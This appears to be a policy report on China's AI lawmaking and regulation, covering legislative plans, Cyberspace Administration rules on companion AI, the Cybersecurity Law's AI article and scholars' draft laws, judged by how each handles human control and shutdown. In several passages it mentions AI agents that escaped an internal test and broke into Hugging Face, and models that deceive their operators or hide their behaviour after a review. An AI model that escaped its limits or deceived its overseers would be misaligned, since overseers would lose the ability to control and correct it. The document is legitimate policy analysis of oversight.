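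Disagreement among ministries over the AI law remains a guess, however, because nobody involved seems to have described it in public. Shared responsibility also does not keep a bill out of the plan. The 2025 annex assigns the draft Financial Law to four agencies, including the central bank and the securities regulator, and still puts it on the stronger list. But joint drafting may well be slow, since the Standing Committee scheduled that law for a first review in 2025 and had to schedule it again in 2026.

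#### Technology that changes too fast

Wang proposed legislating in stages to deal with changing technology. Courts and legislators could first apply existing rules in new ways, for example to the use of copyrighted work to train models. Local governments or the State Council could regulate particular uses, as they already had with connected vehicles. The legislature could then amend existing laws or pass what he called "small, fast, and nimble" laws on urgent problems. A general AI law would deal only with basic questions common to the field.

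Consistent with this, the Standing Committee then amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to add some provisions on AI, while the comprehensive law stayed in the preparatory clause. A narrow amendment also causes less trouble if lawmakers have misjudged the technology.

But speed does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because the State Council took up comprehensive legislation again in 2026, when AI was changing at least as fast. Officials may have felt that another year of regulating had taught them what to put in the law. An NDRC official did say in November 2026 that China would systematically sum up its experience of governing AI as it worked on the law.

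#### Entries that come and go

Zhang argued that the change meant much less than people thought. The Stamp Tax Law and an amendment to the Company Law had dropped out of annual plans for a time and passed anyway. The State Council had repeatedly added and removed a regulation on protecting minors online before adopting it. Some laws passed under different titles from those in the plans. In Zhang's view, the 2025 wording showed that the state wanted a broader system of AI laws, covering data, algorithms and particular uses, with a specialised AI law still at the top.

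The Standing Committee's plans support the general point, as the State Compensation Law shows, and the return of comprehensive legislation a year later suggests that Zhang was right to doubt that the project was dead. Zhang's claim that the new wording reflected an overall acceleration is harder to accept, because mentioning a subject in the introduction was an even weaker commitment than naming a draft on the second list. The fact that other laws came and went also does not explain why this one was dropped in 2025.

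The most likely explanation seems to be caution about industry combined with a preference for passing narrow laws first. This matches what a legislative official said in 2024 and what the Standing Committee did in 2025. It is also consistent with passing a comprehensive law later, which Wang and Zhang both expected.

### The return in 2026

In March 2026 the legislature was still planning to research AI legislation. *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026) listed, by field, the laws that the committee intended to write or revise that year. After this list, Zhao Leji, the committee's chairman, separately promised to "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors". Xu Anbiao, a member of the committee, told the Chinese-language edition of Global Times (2026) that legislating on AI was a global problem and required a balance between regulation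 and protection.

Three days after Zhao's report, Justice Minister He Rong said that China would accelerate research on legislation for AI and the "low-altitude economy" (drones and similar aircraft), according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). She promised regulations on airspace management that year but gave no date for AI legislation.

#### The plans of May 2026

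The stronger language came on 11 May, when the government released both annual plans (Xinhua, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026*, 2026). In the opening text of its plan, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in National Law Review's translation (*China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, 2026). It also promised better laws on important uses of AI and on what AI systems need, including data, computing power and algorithms. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) summarises the passage similarly.

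The word "comprehensive" was important because it brought back the idea of a law covering AI as a whole. The promise of narrower laws beside it resembles the layered system that Zhang had described a year earlier. But the AI law was still not among the 14 laws the State Council had to submit in 2026, or the 28 others it was preparing, which included laws on cybercrime and space. None of the 24 State Council regulations on the plan's main list has AI in its title either. The plan did not assign the AI draft to an agency or set a deadline for it.

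The Standing Committee's plan for 2026 lists 15 bills under review and 19 due for a first review, and AI is in neither group. It comes last among the preparatory projects, in nearly the same clause as in 2024 and 2025, this time next to a project on online violence. The committee's chairpersons approved the plan in principle in December 2025 and revised it on 20 April 2026, so they could have moved AI up after the March session but did not.

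A small change could help an AI bill. Every year the Standing Committee leaves room for unlisted bills needed to carry out the Party leadership's decisions. In 2026 it added developing "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth based on advanced technology, to the purposes that can justify such a bill. In March, Zhao had mentioned research on AI legislation in the same sentence as lawmaking for these productive forces. An AI bill could therefore come up for review without first moving to another list, if the Party wanted it to.

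#### Statements by the Justice Ministry and the planning agency

On 27 May Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng spoke about the year's legislation at a press conference. The English-language Global Times (2026) reported that China would accelerate AI legislation. Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026) gives the Chinese phrase as 加快研究推进, to speed up "researching and advancing" comprehensive legislation. The State Council's plan, two weeks earlier, had apparently omitted the word for research. One verb is weak evidence of hesitation, but it shows that English reports can make the commitment sound firmer than it was.

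The NDRC's briefing on 31 July is even harder to interpret. *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), a report by the technology news site IT之家, says in its headline that the agency will speed up work on the "Artificial Intelligence Law", the title that the State Council had dropped. In the remarks quoted in the report, the spokesman, Jiang Yi, called for technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses for AI risks, and said that people should lead AI's development, but he did not mention a law.

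Those remarks are more relevant to human control than the headline is, because an emergency-response system would be useful if an AI system escaped its operators. He spoke ten days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, though there is no public evidence that the incident prompted his remarks. He also mentioned AI's effects on jobs and the economy, so he had in mind a much wider range of risks than loss of control.

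The clearest statement came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC department for innovation and high technology. Wang said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation to build the main framework of its AI laws, together with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) gives the Chinese wording, which no longer includes "research". The word "foundational" was also new, and it may affect who writes the law, because the NPC's own bodies may organise the drafting of such laws. Wang does not appear to have said who would draft this one.

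The table lists the record in chronological order. English quotations are translations, except those from the official English version of the March 2026 work report.

| Date | Document or speaker | Wording on AI legislation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | A preliminary framework of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025 | Policy goal |
| 2023 | State Council plan | Draft Artificial Intelligence Law | Preparing to submit |
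| 8 May 2024 | Standing Committee plan | "The healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Preparatory, without a title |
| 9 May 2024 | State Council plan | "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" | Preparing to submit |
| March 2025 | Standing Committee work report | More research on legislation in emerging sectors such as AI | Research, apart from the scheduled bills |
| 14 May 2025 | State Council plan | "Advance legislation for the sound development of AI" | General text; on neither list |
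| 14 May 2025 | Standing Committee plan | "The healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Preparatory, without a title |
| 9 March 2026 | Standing Committee work report | "Strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors" | Research, apart from the named bills |
| 12 March 2026 | Justice Minister He Rong | Accelerate research on AI legislation | Spoken statement |
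| 11 May 2026 | State Council plan | "Comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated" | General text; on neither list |
| 11 May 2026 | Standing Committee plan | "The healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Preparatory, without a title |
| 27 May 2026 | Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng | Speed up "researching and advancing" comprehensive legislation | Spoken statement |
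| 31 July 2026 | NDRC briefing | Speed up the "Artificial Intelligence Law" | News headline; not in the quoted remarks |
| 3 November 2026 | Wang Ruomeng, NDRC | Speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation | Spoken statement |

The stronger wording of 2026 came from the State Council and its agencies, while the Standing Committee's entry did not change. As in 2023, the executive was slightly ahead of the legislature in what it announced. None of the Standing Committee's three plans mentions loss of control, and neither do the published passages on AI legislation from the State Council's plans. "Healthy development" could cover human control of AI, but could equally cover subsidies, copyright or data protection.

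### No official draft by December 2026

China seems not to have published an official draft of a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. Caixin noted on 4 November that the country still had no national law specifically on AI. Scholars wrote the complete drafts in circulation, including one that a Zhejiang University group released in October, and the government does not have to use any of them. Officials may well have an internal draft, since the State Council planned to submit a law in 2023 and would have needed a draft to do so. But nobody outside the government can tell whether such a draft would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems.

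The timetable is also uncertain. The current NPC's five-year term should end in early 2028. To pass an AI law before then, its Standing Committee would have to begin the first review by about spring 2027, because the three reviews usually take about ten months. The reviews could go faster if the Party leadership decided the law was urgent.

The next plans should be a better indication than another speech. The Standing Committee's chairpersons approved each of the last three annual plans in principle in December, revised it the following April and released it in May. If they keep to that schedule, the first version of the 2027 plan is due this month and the public will see the plan next spring. Listing an AI law for first review in that plan, or naming an agency to draft it in the State Council's plan, would be a firmer commitment than either body has yet published.

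## Why China's AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration

While a comprehensive AI law was still only planned, companies that offered AI to the Chinese public had to comply with a growing number of narrower rules, most of them from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC's rule on AI companions took effect 200 days after the agency published a first draft. But the narrower rules mainly control what AI systems tell people and do much less about a system that stops obeying its operators.

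### A regulator with two names

The CAC is a state regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, but the same staff also work as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which serves a Party commission that Xi Jinping heads. In April 2026 Niu Yibing, a deputy head of the Party office, said that his office had issued the measures on AI companions with other departments, according to the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通通訊社, although the formal order came from the state regulator and four other departments.

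This arrangement gives the CAC more weight than the low legal rank of its rules suggests, because a ministry that resists the CAC is also resisting the staff of a top Party body. The arrangement also makes it hard to tell whether the State Council or the Party leadership initiated a CAC rule.

The State Council put the CAC in charge of online content in 2014, and three laws from the NPC Standing Committee then extended its authority. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, makes it the coordinator of cybersecurity work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 does the same for online data security. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, requires the CAC to coordinate detailed rules on personal information, including special rules for new technologies such as facial recognition and AI.

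The CAC has therefore used powers granted by the legislature to make rules on AI before the legislature did. But none of the three laws, as originally passed, made the CAC a general regulator of AI, so its rules usually cite several laws. The 2022 rule on synthetic media cites all three and a State Council regulation on internet services. The first draft of the rules on AI companions cited five laws and three regulations. Lawyers at Han Kun, a Chinese firm, explained that the draft had to rely on laws from other fields because China had no law specifically on AI.

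### The companion rule, from draft to enforcement

The CAC published its draft measures on human-like AI interaction on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Lin Wei, president of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, defended the draft in an article on the CAC's social media account. According to Global Times, he said such services blur the boundary between people and machines and could undermine social trust.

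On 10 April 2026 the CAC issued the final measures with the planning agency (NDRC), the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator. According to 聯合新聞網's *中國發布AI擬人化管理辦法 明令不得危害國家安全*, an official gave four main reasons for the measures: harm to minors, threats to information security, danger to life and health, and ethical problems, but not loss of control.

The text had changed a good deal in between. The right-hand column follows City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final measures.

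| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction with a simulated personality | Only continuing emotional interaction; work assistants and research tools without it are exempt |
| A user who threatens suicide | A person takes over the conversation | The provider steps in with help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual relatives or partners; consent needed for other services to under-14s |
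| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| A serious safety problem | Restrict or cut off the user concerned, keep records, tell the authorities | Restrict or stop the service, keep records |
| Fines set by the rule itself | None | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers |

The public comments and the negotiations between departments evidently mattered, making the rules stricter in some ways and looser in others. Children got more protection, and regulators gained the power to impose fines. But providers no longer had to keep staff ready to take over a conversation, which could have been expensive for an app with millions of users.

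#### What a provider has to do

A company that wants to launch a companion app must first assess the app's safety and send the report to its provincial cyberspace office. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”* treats this assessment as separate from the older procedures, which may include model filing, algorithm filing and an ethics review. App stores must check the paperwork before they list the app.

Once the app is running, it must remind users every two hours how long they have been on it, and stop when they ask to leave. The company must do a new assessment when the app reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The provincial office reviews the reports every year and can inspect the premises of a company that did not do its assessment properly. If officials find a significant risk, they can summon the company's head and demand changes.

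Before anyone could be fined under the measures, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that their AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, would end their custom-agent functions on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. In 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University linked the withdrawals to the agents' long-term memory and assigned personalities, which can make users feel they are talking to a real person.

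In June 2025 Shanghai's cyberspace office announced action against generative AI websites that had skipped safety assessments or failed to block prohibited content. Three companies had put their services back online without approval after officials ordered them offline. The office summoned them, demanded corrections and opened formal investigations. Geopolitechs called this the first publicly disclosed case of a Chinese regulator penalising domestic companies under the rules on generative AI and synthetic media.

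### The series since 2022

The AI companion measures are the latest in a series of national rules, most of which each cover one kind of AI service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the dates of the earlier rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

| Subject | In force | Issued by | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
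| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | CAC and three other departments | File influential algorithms; let users turn off personalisation; no unfair price differences |
| Synthetic media | 10 January 2023 | CAC and two ministries | Check and label artificial text, sound and images |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | CAC and six other departments | Lawful training data; no prohibited content; assessment and filing for influential services |
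| Labels on AI content | 1 September 2025 | CAC and three other departments | Visible labels and hidden ones in the file data |
| AI ethics review | 2 April 2026 | Ten departments | Review of ethically sensitive research and development |
| Human-like interaction | 15 July 2026 | CAC and four other departments | Safety assessment; limits on emotional dependence; protection of minors |

Unlike the others, the ethics measures cover research as well as finished products. Ethics committees carry out the reviews, and according to Latham & Watkins, some high-risk activities also need expert review. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes the measures as turning abstract principles into procedures that officials can check. In the same months, the CAC published a draft on digital humans. According to the paper, these texts are connected by one worry, that human-like AI will influence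 people's minds, behaviour and relationships.

### Why the government prefers this route

A departmental rule takes less time to make than a law. The CAC approved the synthetic media rule at one of its own meetings on 3 November 2022, obtained the consent of two ministries and issued it on 25 November. The companion measures took about three and a half months from published draft to final text, while a law that needs three reviews takes about ten months on average. Neither figure includes the drafting beforehand, which has already lasted more than three years for the comprehensive law.

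Rules are also easier to revise, since the departments that issued them can change them without a vote in the legislature. Both the generative AI measures and the companion measures have "interim" in their titles. The CAC set fairly general labeling duties in the synthetic media rule and added the technical details in 2025, after companies had had more than two years to try out the general duties. A mistake in a narrow rule also affects only one kind of service.

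The government already had people to enforce the rules. Provincial cyberspace offices had supervised online content for years before they began to receive safety assessments of AI. Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that China could reuse the methods it had developed for social media, games and online shopping. This experience helps with finding prohibited images, but it helps less with finding out whether a model deceives its operators, which takes different skills.

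Finally, a rule can leave disputes between ministries unsettled. The companion measures make the CAC the coordinator and require every other department to act within its existing duties, so no department has to give up power. A comprehensive law would probably have to specify who inspects developers and who can stop them.

The departments still have to agree on each text. The CAC put out the companion draft alone but needed four partners for the final version. Other bodies also write their own policies. In November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft opinions under which AI companies should prevent illegal outputs and have emergency procedures, according to 經濟通通訊社's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). Under the draft, a company that had taken reasonable precautions could face less legal liability. Developers may therefore receive overlapping instructions from several offices.

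### What a departmental rule cannot do

#### Large fines

Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a departmental rule can create a fine only if no law or State Council regulation already covers the violation. In a 2021 notice, the State Council capped such fines at 100,000 yuan in ordinary cases and 200,000 yuan for violations that endanger life, health or financial security and cause actual harm. A department needs the State Council's approval to set a higher fine.

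The companion measures set their maximum fines at the two ordinary limits. The higher limit is roughly $30,000, while the fine in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would start at $1 million a day. Chinese officials can impose much larger fines if a company has also broken a law. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. But a model could escape from its operators without mishandling personal information, and those fines would then not apply.

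An order to stop a service is a bigger threat to a company than the fine. It may also be easier to challenge, because the only penalties the Administrative Penalty Law lets departmental rules create are warnings, official criticism and fines. The CAC could reply that a stop order corrects a violation and is not a penalty. A law that clearly gave the CAC the power to stop a service would remove the doubt.

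#### Licences

Under the Administrative Licensing Law, only a law or the State Council can create a nationwide licence. A ministry's rules can only fill in the details of an existing licence, so the CAC cannot write a rule requiring developers to obtain a licence before they train a powerful model.

It relies instead on filing and safety assessments. For public services the difference can be small in practice, as the three companies in Shanghai found when they went back online without approval. But filing gives the CAC no control over whether a company starts training a model.

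In 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed an AI law with a "negative list". According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), companies would need a government permit before developing or releasing anything on the list. The CAC could not introduce such a system through its own rules.

#### Authority over other ministries

Departmental rules have equal rank, and each applies within its issuer's field. If two conflict, the State Council decides. When a matter falls under several departments, the Legislation Law requires them to issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation, which explains the long lists of signatories. The CAC cannot use a rule to take over another ministry's powers.

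The rules' low rank also matters in court. When a company sues an agency, Chinese judges must apply laws and State Council regulations, but they only "refer to" departmental rules and can disregard any that conflict with higher law.

#### Models that the public cannot use

The generative AI measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. The companion measures also apply only to public services. The CAC and its partners chose this limit, which the Legislation Law does not require. But they would need a basis in higher law to go further, and the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information provide only a partial basis for regulating how a company tests a model on its own computers.

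If a Chinese company's agents got out of an internal test and broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did, neither set of measures would require the developer to report it. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents might require the break-in to be reported, but they were not designed for finding out why the agents had ignored their limits.

### What the rules do about loss of control

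The CAC's rules contain several phrases that sound like human control of AI. Most of them turn out to concern content.

The rule on recommendation algorithms requires platforms to let people overrule the algorithm, so that home pages and lists of popular searches display information in line with "mainstream values". The synthetic media rule calls for "secure and controllable" technical safeguards without specifying what they must be able to do. The generative AI measures require providers to intervene in a model's behaviour only when they find illegal content. Providers must then stop producing it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and tell the authorities.

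Article 3 of the December draft on companions said that regulation should "prevent abuse and loss of control" (防止滥用失控). The final text replaced this with a wish that services be a force for good. The draft's phrase probably referred loosely to services getting out of hand, and no specific duty depended on it, so removing it changed little in practice. But the removal did take an official mention of the risk out of a binding rule.

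Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, classifies Article 9 of the measures under "human oversight". The article requires companies to check their algorithms, review ethics, prepare for emergencies and employ suitable staff and technology to manage content. It does not require anyone to watch what a model does on its own or to be able to overrule it.

Three other clauses come closer:

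- Article 10 requires providers to monitor the safety of a service throughout its life, correct "system deviations" and keep network logs.
- Article 19 requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it to prolong the conversation.
- Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk in its service to restrict functions or stop offering the service, and to keep records.

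Article 19 provides a kind of off switch, but it ends only one person's conversation, and the model keeps running for everyone else. Article 24 is the closest the CAC's rules come to an emergency shutdown. It is broad enough to cover a companion app that began manipulating users against its developer's instructions, and the provider would have to act without waiting for an official order.

Article 24 does not define "major safety risk" or require companies to test whether they can shut a system down. Stopping a service to users does not necessarily stop the model behind it. The final version dropped the draft's duty to report to the authorities, but a risk that may affect national security or the public interest still triggers a safety assessment, which goes to the provincial office. China's measures are better than the American Kill Switch Act on record-keeping because they require logs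 at all times, while the bill's duty to preserve evidence would begin only with a government order.

The measures' biggest gap is in the kind of AI they cover. Sang told 科技日报 that they exclude agents that only perform tasks, because such agents do not offer continuing emotional interaction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were of this kind, so the measures regulate companion chatbots more closely than agents that can break into computers.

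Ethics review might catch some of what the service rules miss, because it applies while a system is in development. China's general ethics measures, in force since December 2023, already required experts to re-examine plans for highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings where they could endanger safety or health. A competent committee could ask how people would stop such a system and refuse approval without a good answer. But committees mostly judge plans and return to a project periodically, so they might not notice a model that behaved well during the review and hid what it was doing a month later.

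Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that companion robots should have a physical emergency stop. One manufacturer had just announced more than 13,000 orders for a full-size humanoid robot. Zhang offered the emergency stop as design advice, and it would be of limited use if the model controlling the robot ran on a distant server.

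The CAC's rules impose binding duties, which the bills in Congress do not. But hardly any of those duties address loss of control, and Article 24 does so only incidentally. Chinese officials can also require providers to explain their training data and how their algorithms work, with or without the companies' consent, but only for generative AI services offered to the public. The voluntary American review does not give officials that power.

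### Targeted rules or a statute

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued for targeted rules in an interview with Legal Daily. Like Wang Hongyu in 2024, he wants "small, fast, nimble" rules and local experiments to come before a national law, and he says such rules have already worked against specific problems like the misuse of facial recognition. He thinks industries use AI so differently that one law for all of them would end up as a set of empty principles. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview, calls this danger "excessive generality".

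Zhi thinks the time for a comprehensive law will come when lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the existing rules work. These conditions are sensible, but they include no test for when China has met them. AI keeps changing, so someone could say every year that it is too early for a law.

Waiting for experience makes more sense for a risk like addictive chatbots, where regulators can learn from the first complaints and write a better rule the next year, than for a severe loss of control, after which they cannot count on a second chance. Loss of control is also hard to fit into a system organised by use, because the same model can answer customer-service questions and write software, and if it deceives its operators, the problem is in the model rather than in either use.

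Zhang Linghan defended the State Council's change of wording in 2025, but wrote that questions such as AI's legal status, the structure of governance and liability need one comprehensive law. Dai also thinks a law should set out who makes which decisions and by what procedure. Issuing rules one at a time has let the ministries avoid that question, but it would become urgent if officials had to decide within hours whether to shut down a widely used model.

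Zhi also wants to raise the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessments to a higher legal level within three to five years, to give them more authority, so he and the supporters of a statute differ mainly over timing. The scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin criticise the companion measures for weak definitions and an unclear division of duties among providers, but the departments could correct both without a new law.

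A statute would not necessarily cover loss of control either. Zhi's priorities for the next few years are data, intellectual property and liability, and a comprehensive law built around those subjects could still omit loss of control. The scholars' 2023 draft included human control of autonomous AI, but an official text might not. According to DigiChina, scholars drafted a Personal Information Protection Law in 2005, but little of their draft survived in the law that took effect in 2021.

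China could avoid a wait of that length by passing a narrow law on frontier models, because the Standing Committee would not have to settle copyright, data ownership and the legal status of AI first. The law would require companies to report escapes from internal tests and to keep a working means of shutdown. It would suit Zhi's preference for small, fast legislation and could still provide the penalties and the reach inside companies that a CAC rule lacks.

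## What Chinese laws and draft laws say about human control

China has no law specifically on frontier models, and the government has not published a draft of one. The NPC Standing Committee's main AI legislation is a single article in the Cybersecurity Law. By early December 2026, the committee had also begun reviewing a bill on self-driving cars and had ratified the agreement founding an international AI organisation. Scholars have drafted much more detailed clauses on human control, but these have no official standing.

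### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. They included the law's first article on AI, which Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) connected with a shift towards rules for particular sectors. The new Article 20 gives the state five tasks:

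- support basic AI research and work on key technologies such as algorithms;
- promote the building of training data resources and computing power;
- improve ethical norms for AI;
- strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision;
- promote the use and sound development of AI.

A second paragraph encourages the use of AI to improve cybersecurity.

Article 20 is a statement of policy that a developer could hardly break. It does not require developers to monitor their models, assess them or be able to stop them. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) translates the whole amendment, and none of the amendment's penalty clauses refers to Article 20. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes the article as declaring what the state will support.

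The article could still help the CAC, because departmental rules need a basis in higher law and a statute now mentions safety supervision of AI. But the article does not name a regulator or list any powers, so a company could argue that its general wording does not justify a burdensome new rule. The legal scholar Zou Xuegeng thinks the amendment mainly confirms in statute what regulators had already been doing under narrower rules (Guangming Daily, translated in Cowhig 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*).

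The legislature went further than the executive's draft by adding the AI article, though it added only a policy. The CAC had begun the amendment in 2022, but the draft that the Standing Committee first reviewed in 2025 did not include the article. After some committee members, local authorities and members of the public asked for the law to address AI, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee wrote the new text. CAC officials attended one of its meetings.

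The legislature was probably not thinking about loss of control. Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, said the revision would address the challenges AI creates for the online environment, according to China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025). Zou's examples of harm are frauds that criminals commit with fake faces and cloned voices. The term "risk monitoring" is broad enough to cover a model that evades its operators, but neither Wang nor Zou mentions that possibility.

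Another part of the amendment might matter more if AI agents escaped. It raised the maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan, if the consequences are as grave as a large data leak. A developer whose agents got out through a badly secured network might have to pay this fine. But a developer with good network security could lose control of a model without neglecting those duties.

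The amendment also widens the law's reach abroad. The old law held overseas parties responsible for serious attacks on critical infrastructure, while the new one covers any overseas activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. If the consequences are serious, officials can freeze the party's assets. They might use this clause against an American company whose test agents had broken into a Chinese hospital's computers, but it is unclear whether it applies to accidents.

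### Self-driving cars

The Standing Committee first reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026. Justice Minister He Rong presented it on behalf of the State Council. The revision has a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, defined as cars that do all the driving under the conditions they were designed for. Cars that only assist the driver stay under the ordinary rules.

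Beijing News describes the chapter's main duties. A self-driving car must pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules, and its owner must register it. The manufacturer or importer must make sure that nobody can switch on the self-driving function outside its design conditions. A function designed only for motorways, for example, would have to stay off in a village. Nobody may alter the function without authorisation.

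If a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer receives the penalty. A company that thinks its system was not to blame has to prove it. After an accident, the police can collect the car's data.

The chapter deals with loss of control only in a limited sense, because a car that exceeds its limits can kill people but has one task and cannot copy itself onto another company's servers. The chapter also legally allows people to hand over control. Zheng Zhifeng, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told China Youth Daily that users of a self-driving car do not have to drive at all while the system is running, and that some models may have no steering wheel. The published summaries do not mention a duty to give passengers an emergency stop.

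The chapter is more useful as a model for a law on AI agents. Under the same rules, a developer could run an agent only in conditions for which the agent had passed tests, and would be responsible for what the agent did unless it could show that the agent was not the cause. Investigators could take the logs without the developer's permission. Hawley's subcommittee had no such rules to rely on when it wanted to know what OpenAI's agents had done. The approach would be harder to apply to general-purpose agents than to traffic, where tests can check known rules, because nobody can list every situation in which such an agent might work.

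The legislature has been slower than other bodies to regulate self-driving cars. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how rules on autonomous driving grew from local trials into national standards. A compulsory standard, due to take effect on 1 July 2027, will require self-driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver, according to Zaobao. The Supreme People's Court also acted before the Standing Committee, issuing guidance on 7 September that lets judges order companies to hand over driving records after an accident, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026). The Standing Committee did not pass the revised traffic law at its next session, which ended on 6 November.

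### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At that November session, the Standing Committee ratified the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The executive had signed the agreement in Shanghai in July.

An agreement of this kind normally creates obligations for governments, not companies. Countries could eventually use the organisation to negotiate common tests or warn each other about escaped agents. But ratification alone would not impose a binding duty on developers or give Chinese officials new power to inspect or stop a model.

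### Two scholars' drafts compared

Scholars have been more specific about human control than the legislature. In August 2023, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published a model law as a reference for legislators, and it later produced a second version. Zhang Linghan and scholars from several other institutions, including Zheng, released another complete draft in March 2024. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) explains that some such drafts feed directly into official bills, while others have no effect.

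A Zhejiang University group added its draft in October 2026. The group could take the Hugging Face incident into account, while the two earlier drafts were written when agents were much less capable. Both earlier drafts are available in English, the first as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) and the second as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The table compares the clauses most relevant to loss of control. A foundation model is a large model that other developers can adapt for many uses.

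| Subject | CASS model law, 2023 | Zhang group's draft, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules for | Products on a "negative list"; separate duties for foundation models | "Critical AI", including large foundation models; separate duties for general-purpose AI |
| Permission | A permit before research or release, for anything on the list | Registration; a licence only if other laws or regulations require one |
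| Human intervention | Providers on the list must ensure that people can take over at any time | All developers and providers must set up human supervision and audits |
| Shutdown | Developers suspend a product with an unresolved risk; regulators can order activities to stop | Developers of critical AI "may" interrupt operation; regulators can suspend business after serious violations |
| Incident reports | Providers report to the government | Developers and providers report major incidents |
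| Highest general fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of annual revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover |

#### The CASS model law

The CASS draft has the clearest requirement for human control. Article 4 calls for people to be able to "continuously supervise and control AI", a general principle that the draft's main penalty clause does not cover. However, breaching a later duty to let people take over an automated system at any time carries a fine.

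The duty to allow a takeover applies only to providers of products on the negative list. Regulators would write that list based on how important a product is and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally obtained it. Because those harms all result from what people do to an AI system, a model that is dangerous because it resists its own operators doesn't fit the criteria well, though regulators might still list it. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the organisation behind the English translation, called the draft "hazy" about which abilities would count as high-risk, but he saw its clauses on foundation models and human control as evidence that Chinese and international experts were moving closer together.

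The permit would be a strong control on products on the list, because a company would need it before starting research. An applicant would have to show that it had staff trained in human supervision, technical means of keeping the system controllable, and an emergency plan. After a preliminary review, regulators would normally have 45 days to decide. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licences for powerful models a month after CASS published its draft, and both were still proposals three years later.

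The draft would also require an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the development of foundation models. This body could ask difficult questions before a model's release, but the draft does not give it the power to block the release.

#### The 2024 draft

The 2024 draft relies more on inspection than on permits. Developers of critical AI would have to assess its safety at least once a year and fix any problems they find. Regulators could inspect and test these systems at random, and would organise regular emergency drills for providers. The American Kill Switch Act does not expressly require companies to practise a shutdown, so the drills would improve on it if they included one.

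The 2024 draft is weaker on shutdown. A developer "may" interrupt a system when necessary and should restart it promptly once the risk has gone. A company that delayed a shutdown to avoid losing customers would not clearly be breaking this clause.

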